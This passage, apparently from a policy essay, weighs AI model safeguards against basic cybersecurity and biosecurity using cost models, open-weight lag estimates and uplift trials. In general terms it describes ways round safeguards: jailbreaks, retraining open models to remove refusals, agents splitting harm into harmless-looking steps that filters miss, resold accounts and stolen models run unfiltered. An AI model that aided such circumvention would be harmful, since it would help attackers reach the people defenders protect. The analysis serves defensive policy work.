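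However, much of the work those firms need is unrestricted. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. The restrictions mostly affect specialists who need to prove that an attack would work.

Governments can also restrict access, and with less warning. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access overnight. They recommend that such countries keep open-weight models as partial insurance. Open-weight models weaken safeguards against attackers, but they also help protect defenders from losing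 access.

### The next-best source

An attacker doesn't have to beat a model's safeguards if another source can do the job for slightly more money. Let *P* be the price of the job on the safeguarded model without its safeguards, and *A* the price from the next-best source, which may be an open-weight model, a less careful developer or a human hacker. The attacker pays either *P + B* or *A*, whichever is lower. So if the safeguarded model is the cheaper one to begin with, its safeguards raise his costs by

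*min(B, A − P)*

Suppose a job costs an attacker $168 on the safeguarded model, and getting past the safeguards costs another $400. If the only alternative is a human expert who charges $2,000, the attacker pays the extra $400. If an open-weight model can do the job for $250, he uses that instead, and the safeguards add only $82 to his costs. Making the safeguards ten times as hard to beat would not increase that amount, because he would still use the open-weight model.

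For the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, *A − P* was probably close to zero or negative, because a cheap open model was good enough to exploit the simple weaknesses they targeted. When the newest closed models are the only AI models that can do a job, the alternative is a skilled human team or nothing, so the attacker bears the full cost of beating the safeguards.

Other closed models are substitutes too. Safeguards vary in strength, so a criminal can choose the least protected model that can do the work. One developer's stronger safeguards may therefore mostly move attackers to a competitor, much as steering locks on new cars moved thieves to old ones.

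Someone who buys access from one of the illegal resellers that the NCSC has described doesn't have to show an identity document and can replace a banned login for only the price of another, but still faces the model's refusals and filters. In the formula for *B*, resale therefore lowers *R* but does not change *J*. A resold verified account would be far more damaging, because the model refuses fewer requests from verified accounts.

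### How far open-weight models lag

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 report used outside data to put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. The lag in hacking seems to depend on the task.

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the Institute's easier test network, in April 2026. Kimi K3 could also finish it, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, planned to publish the model's files by 27 July. By that measure the lag was under four months. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models finished six or seven runs in ten, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3, so the lag in reliable performance is longer.

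Open-weight models trail closed models most at writing difficult exploits. On ExploitBench, the best open-weight score rose from 24% to 32% with Kimi K3 in July and to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 in August, but GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in September. GLM-5.3 had already matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws.

For these comparisons, the British and American testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for an attacker with an ordinary account is therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

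In February 2026, the Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to eight months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 3.3 times as long as the best open ones can. Newer models have improved faster than that estimate, so the gap would be larger if open models have not sped up as much.

### What the delay is worth

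Until an open-weight model matches the best closed model, safeguards on the closed model keep its abilities from anyone who can't bypass them. Once one does, that protection ends, and developers can't recall files that people have already downloaded. So for any given ability, safeguards mainly delay attackers. Each time closed models improve, a new delay begins, which keeps many attackers several months behind the best defenders.

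The value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose selected defenders use a new closed model to find a flaw, and attackers can find the same flaw only when open-weight models catch up. If owners patch 90% of vulnerable machines in 180 days, the share still open at that point is:

| | Lag of four months | Lag of eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Fix ready at once | 22% | 5% |
| Fix ready after 90 days | 68% | 15% |

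Without a head start, the share of machines left unprotected would be 100%. The 90-day case roughly matches the deadline that Google's Project Zero gives software makers. In that case, a four-month lag protects only about a third of the machines, because writing the fix takes three of the four months. A faster fix helps almost as much as a longer lag. With a four-month lag, cutting the time to a fix from 90 days to zero lowers the unprotected share from 68% to 22%, while doubling the lag and keeping the 90 days lowers it to 15%.

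The table is too optimistic for flaws that attackers can work out from the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes one author doing this within hours. For such flaws, the delay ends when the software maker publishes the patch, even if open-weight models are still months behind at finding flaws. Defenders still gain something because a patch exists before the first attack, but they have little time to install it, and owners who never patch gain nothing.

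Restricted release is therefore most useful to companies that run their own software for all their customers, such as cloud providers, because they can find a flaw and fix it on all their machines before publishing anything. It is much less useful to a manufacturer whose customers install updates once a year.

### The argument over who bears the burden

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* makes the strongest case against relying on safeguards. Removing exploits from a model's training data doesn't remove its ability to reason about code. Retraining an open model can cheaply undo its refusals. Filters check individual messages, so they can miss an agent that does harm through a series of harmless-looking steps. Once a model's files are public, its developer can no longer update the safeguards or control who uses it. The paper concludes that attackers will have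 capable hacking agents whatever the leading companies do, and that defenders who can't use such agents will be unable to predict the attacks.

This argument applies to attackers for whom an open model is good enough, and there were many of them in autumn 2026. It is weaker for jobs that open models can't yet do. The paper proposes that developers build hacking agents under controls, confine them to audited test networks and use what they learn to train agents that only defend, which is closer to Daybreak Red than to unrestricted release.

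Refusals now mainly stop attackers who don't know they can run Artex on an open model or can't set it up. Supporters of safeguards say that they stop the least skilled attackers, because a novice is unlikely to attempt a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours and may give up at the first refusal, as some burglars do when a first attempt fails. This argument was stronger before beginners could use Artex.

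Supporters also argue that safeguards produce evidence. An attacker who uses a company's service leaves a record there, as GTG-1002 did, while one who runs an open model does not. Monitoring produces this evidence, and refusals can undermine it. If a model refuses everything suspicious, careful attackers move to models that nobody monitors, and investigators can no longer track them. A developer might learn more by letting a suspect continue for a while, but the suspect could do more harm in that time.

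The best argument for safeguards is that, as long as open models can't match GPT-6.2 Astra against a hardened network, safeguards on the strongest models keep some attacks expensive that would otherwise be cheap. These safeguards also hinder defenders the most, because the newest model has the tightest filters and the longest queue for access.

### Withholding models and findings

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. During the pause, an attacker with an ordinary account can't try to jailbreak the new models unless he steals or buys access from someone who has it. If open-weight developers catch up at the same speed regardless, the pause also lengthens the period in which selected defenders have the model and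 most attackers don't. Meanwhile, the other customers who would have used the model go without it, and most of them have nothing to do with security.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

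Keeping a finding secret is harder than restricting a model. Someone who obtains a written attack may not need AI to use it, so one leak could end the protection. Another laboratory may also find the same weakness with its own model. Defenders need longer to replace an encryption method than to install an ordinary patch, because they can patch one machine at a time but must change the equipment at both ends of every encrypted connection. That can take years, and open-weight models are only months behind frontier models.

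## Comparing basic security with model safeguards

A model safeguard raises the cost of using one tool, while a patch or a second login check raises the cost of attacking one target. Comparing them requires listing every route an attacker could take to the same goal and what each would cost.

### The next-cheapest route

If the routes cost *c₁*, *c₂* and so on, and the prize is worth *V*, an attacker who wants money attacks when

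*V > min(c₁, c₂, …)*

Raising the cost of an attacker's cheapest route helps only until it exceeds the cost of the next cheapest, when the attacker switches. Model safeguards push attackers to other tools, such as a less protected model or a bought password, while basic security pushes them to other targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's files are worth $3,000 to an extortionist, who could get in with:

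| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| A stolen password | $50 |
| A known flaw that nobody has patched | $100 |
| An unknown flaw, found with a frontier model | $2,000 |
| An unknown flaw, found with an open-weight model | $5,000 |

Assume that basic security closes the first two routes completely and that safeguards close the third.

| Defences in place | Cheapest route left | Profit from a $3,000 prize | Profit from a $10,000 prize |
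|---|---|---|---|
| None | Password, $50 | $2,950 | $9,950 |
| Safeguards only | Password, $50 | $2,950 | $9,950 |
| Basic security only | Frontier model, $2,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Both | Open-weight model, $5,000 | None; he would lose $2,000 | $5,000 |

Model safeguards alone change nothing, because the extortionist would not have used the frontier model anyway. Basic security alone cuts his profit by two-thirds but leaves the attack worthwhile. With both in place, he gives up unless the prize is $10,000, in which case he still makes $5,000.

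So how much risk each defence removes depends on whether the other is in place. In this example, basic security alone protects companies whose files are worth less than $2,000 to a criminal. Safeguards extend that protection to files worth up to $5,000, but only at companies that already have basic security. Most companies don't, so safeguards currently protect only a minority from break-ins.

If the open-weight model catches up, so that its route also costs $2,000, safeguards add nothing to the extortionist's cost, even at a well-run company. Basic security still raises that cost from $50 to $2,000, but it also loses value as AI gets cheaper. If anyone could find and use an unknown flaw for $80, closing the password and patching routes would raise the extortionist's cost by only $30. The example's $2,000 may already be too high, since GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into the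 Zero Energy network for far less.

The example also counts the whole cost of the unknown flaw against one victim. If ten companies run the same software, an attacker using the open-weight route spends $500 per company, and a $3,000 prize is profitable even against both defences. Limited privileges and network monitoring are more useful here than they appear in the table, because an attacker has to overcome them again at every company.

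Safeguards do have one advantage over patches, in that a safeguard raises the cost of using that model against every target. Closing the cheap routes into one company may only send the extortionist to another.

### How much one firm should spend

The usual answer in the economics of security comes from Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, published in 2002. Let *v* be the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, *L* the loss from a breach, and *S(z, v)* the chance of a breach after the firm spends *z*. The firm gains

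*[v − S(z, v)] · L − z*

and should keep spending until one more pound reduces the expected loss by only one pound. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of *S*, the best amount *z\** obeys

*z\* ≤ vL / e*

where *e* is about 2.718. A firm should therefore never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later extended the result to many other forms of *S*.

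For the small firm that faced a 1% yearly chance of losing £100,000, the ceiling on security spending is £368 a year, rising to about £1,100 if AI triples the chance of an attack. Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm need not start with its most vulnerable systems, since those may cost too much to protect.

The formula takes *v* as given, but *v* depends on what attackers can do and on how well other firms defend themselves. Maryland Smith (2026), the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, acknowledges that the model is static and suggests updating its inputs as threats change. That may be hard now that the cost of an attack can halve between two versions of an AI model.

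### Who pays

*L* includes only the firm's own loss, and other people often bear much of the damage. If a clinic bears only a fifth of the harm when its patients' records leak, its own interest justifies spending at most about 7% of the total expected loss, not 37%. Lawsuits can move some of the harm back to the firm. Surnow's *Who Pays?* puts Equifax's legal settlements at $575–700 million, plus at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. A small company would go bankrupt long before it paid its customers' losses in full.

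A few developers pay for model safeguards, which also block some honest customers' work, while basic security needs action from millions of organisations. If each of the 5 million British organisations eligible for Cyber Essentials spent a hypothetical £1,000 a year, the total would be £5 billion. A government that wants quick results will find it much easier to press a handful of AI companies. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, suggest that this ease is part of the appeal of restricting models. An American president can impose restrictions alone, whereas protecting society at large takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

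The costs of protection don't fall on groups in proportion to their exposure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, who considered AI developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, calls the old reliance on attackers' indifference "secure by apathy" and complains that the companies able to fix the problem aren't responsible for doing so.

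Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most. Rich companies attract more attackers but can afford good security, and they also got the best defensive AI first. Even after Anthropic extended Claude Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, access went mostly to multinationals. She proposes that AI developers or a trusted third party scan small firms' networks, so that the firms benefit from the model without access to it. She also wants the American government to decide when makers of insecure software are liable for attacks on their customers. Liability seems the more promising idea, since a software maker can fix a flaw once for everybody, while each customer has to install the fix separately.

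Some organisations can't afford basic security. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends public money and technical help for important non-profits and for bodies such as municipal water systems and electric utilities. The case for a subsidy is strongest where most of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the organisation, as it would with a water company.

### Criminals, extortionists and spies

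Mass criminals earn little per victim, so basic security provides most of the protection against them. Raising the cost of breaking into a machine from $50 to $2,000 makes the attack unprofitable. Model safeguards matter much less, because the stolen passwords and old flaws these criminals use would work without a frontier model.

Fraud is harder for both basic security and model safeguards to stop. Software patches don't protect people from being deceived, and a model can't easily tell a fraudulent message from an honest one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* points out that the same persuasive email can serve for marketing or phishing, so a criminal needn't trick the model into writing it. It recommends defending the places where attackers use the output, with email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. The same reasoning favours banks' delays and checks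 on payments to new recipients, which work whether a machine or a person wrote the message.

Extortionists who pick large companies have much more to gain. Yanluowang demanded at least $300,000 each time, so even the $5,000 route is cheap by comparison. The price of AI deters such a gang only if cheaper models can't do the job and skilled people are scarce. Safeguards on the strongest models are valuable as long as both conditions hold. Good monitoring and backups also make detection more likely and payment harder to get.

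Suppose the files in the example were worth $1 million to a spy agency. Both defences together would cut its net gain from $999,950 to $995,000, about half a per cent. A state can also employ its own experts or use an open model, as Vapor Panda did, and it seldom gives up on the ministry it has chosen. Basic security still forces it to use better methods and take more time, and every extra step gives the ministry a chance to notice.

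### What the trials in biology found

Someone who wants to cause mass casualties has fewer methods to choose from. Most terrorists keep to guns and bombs because these are cheap and serve their purpose, but such weapons can't start a pandemic. If the next-best method is far more expensive or doesn't exist, the attacker can't easily avoid an added obstacle by switching methods. The value of safeguards against him then depends on how much AI would otherwise help him.

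AI helps novices a great deal with biology done at a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models beat experts who had used only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as possible.

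A randomised laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave a different result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks related to making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

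Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of the success rate, so it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller steps, though the overall advantage was not statistically significant. The trial is stronger evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists.

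The outcome surprised forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people, including virologists and people with strong forecasting records, to predict it. Their median guess was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again cut their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that 7% would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

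That forecast may be too low. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. So at most 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded at the manual part, compared with 16% of the whole group at the complete task.

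The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, the finding weakens the reassuring explanation that beginners fail because they lack practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience as a defence.

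Trials of beginners may miss the people who matter most. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations, but Gounder notes that no law required it to. Trained scientists already have the hands-on skills, so a model could help them much more or much less than it helps novices.

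### Where there is no patch

Software makers can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every machine, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and more months to distribute, and the outbreak keeps spreading in the meantime. Most break-ins also harm a limited number of victims, and defenders can learn from them, whereas one successful release of a contagious disease could be a catastrophe. Preventing the attempt therefore matters much more in biology, which makes model safeguards more important there than against ransomware.

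Biology has equivalents of basic security. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and their orders, much as a login check screens users. Governments can track dangerous materials and equipment. Disease surveillance, which looks for unusual outbreaks early, resembles network monitoring, and stocks of medicines and protective equipment resemble backups. Like a patch, DNA screening works whatever tool the attacker used, including an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

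The next-cheapest rule applies to screening too. If one supplier or country checks orders carefully, a buyer can try another. Screening also depends on recognising dangerous orders, usually by comparing them with a list. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists won't be enough once people can design new organisms fairly easily. Researchers have already shown that protein-design software could produce variants that screening did not reliably catch, and they then helped to improve the screening.

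In August 2026 RAND proposed nine overlapping measures against attacks at least about ten times as damaging as COVID-19. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that RAND sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from poorly funded individuals to states nearly as advanced as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can get both, so other governments have to deter it. Ideologically driven groups are hard to deter but easier to disrupt. ScholarPeer adds that several of the measures weaken if the United States acts alone, and that the hardest take more than four years to build. Model safeguards can at least cover part of that time, if open-weight models don't catch up first.

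Preparedness may also discourage attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, presumably because an outbreak that doctors can contain is less useful as a weapon. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends investing in AI for disease surveillance and in repeatable trials of how much AI helps people with biology. Repeated trials would be especially useful because the best current laboratory evidence is on models more than a year old.

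The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to estimating the combined effect of both kinds of defence. The institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Scenario for 2028 | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% |
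| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

On these figures, the two measures remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts were guessing about events that have almost no precedent, and most of them expected some of the AI abilities in the survey to arrive only after 2030, though one of these had arrived by April 2025. The model safeguards in the scenario also required frontier models to stay closed, which goes well beyond what governments now demand. The estimate therefore ignores that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which limits safeguards in practice.

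### How experts rank the two approaches

For computer attacks, most analysts who compare the approaches put general resilience first. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting models relies on a single chokepoint, and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. They add that restrictions burden innocent people, would have to grow stricter as the technology spread, and could fail suddenly if someone found a cheaper way to train models. Better defences, they argue, work wherever the attack comes from.

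They support this with history. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain kinds of flaw, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because turning those tools' results into a break-in took skill, and an AI agent can now do much of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance for a time and that restricting access might help in the short run.

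In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of training. The best model costs more to build each year, while matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. She therefore argues that keeping dangerous abilities out of other people's hands can't be the main strategy for more than a couple of years, though she would keep such measures as part of a broader one. Experts at the US National Academies agreed in June 2026 that restricting access may give defenders time, but that long-term security depends more on resilient systems (Galvin 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). One of them, Nadya Bliss, added that companies will keep putting new products ahead of security unless they have an incentive to provide it.

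Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, questioned 111 American national security specialists about AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57% thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. The specialists still expected basic cybersecurity failures to be the most likely cause of many AI-related harms, including the theft of AI models, and saw the main difficulty as deploying defences at scale, not inventing them. Since a thief can run a stolen model without its filters, safeguards also depend on basic security at the companies that build the models.

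Surveys give less support to the idea that either approach is enough. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues in late 2025 put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, such as one causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% over five years, even with practical countermeasures. A computer worm could meet that definition through financial losses alone, so the estimate is a poor measure of the risk of mass death.

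Specialists in biology are less inclined to choose between basic security and model safeguards. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured combining model safeguards and access controls with DNA screening. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) rated proposed measures by feasibility and effectiveness. Their seven priorities include removing dangerous information from models, filtering what biological design software produces, enforcing existing controls on materials, improving disease surveillance and checking records before a company makes the DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the physical steps, because an attacker has to get through those even with perfect instructions. This is a good argument for building physical defences, but it would justify relaxing model safeguards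 only once those defences were working, and some of RAND's will take more than four years.
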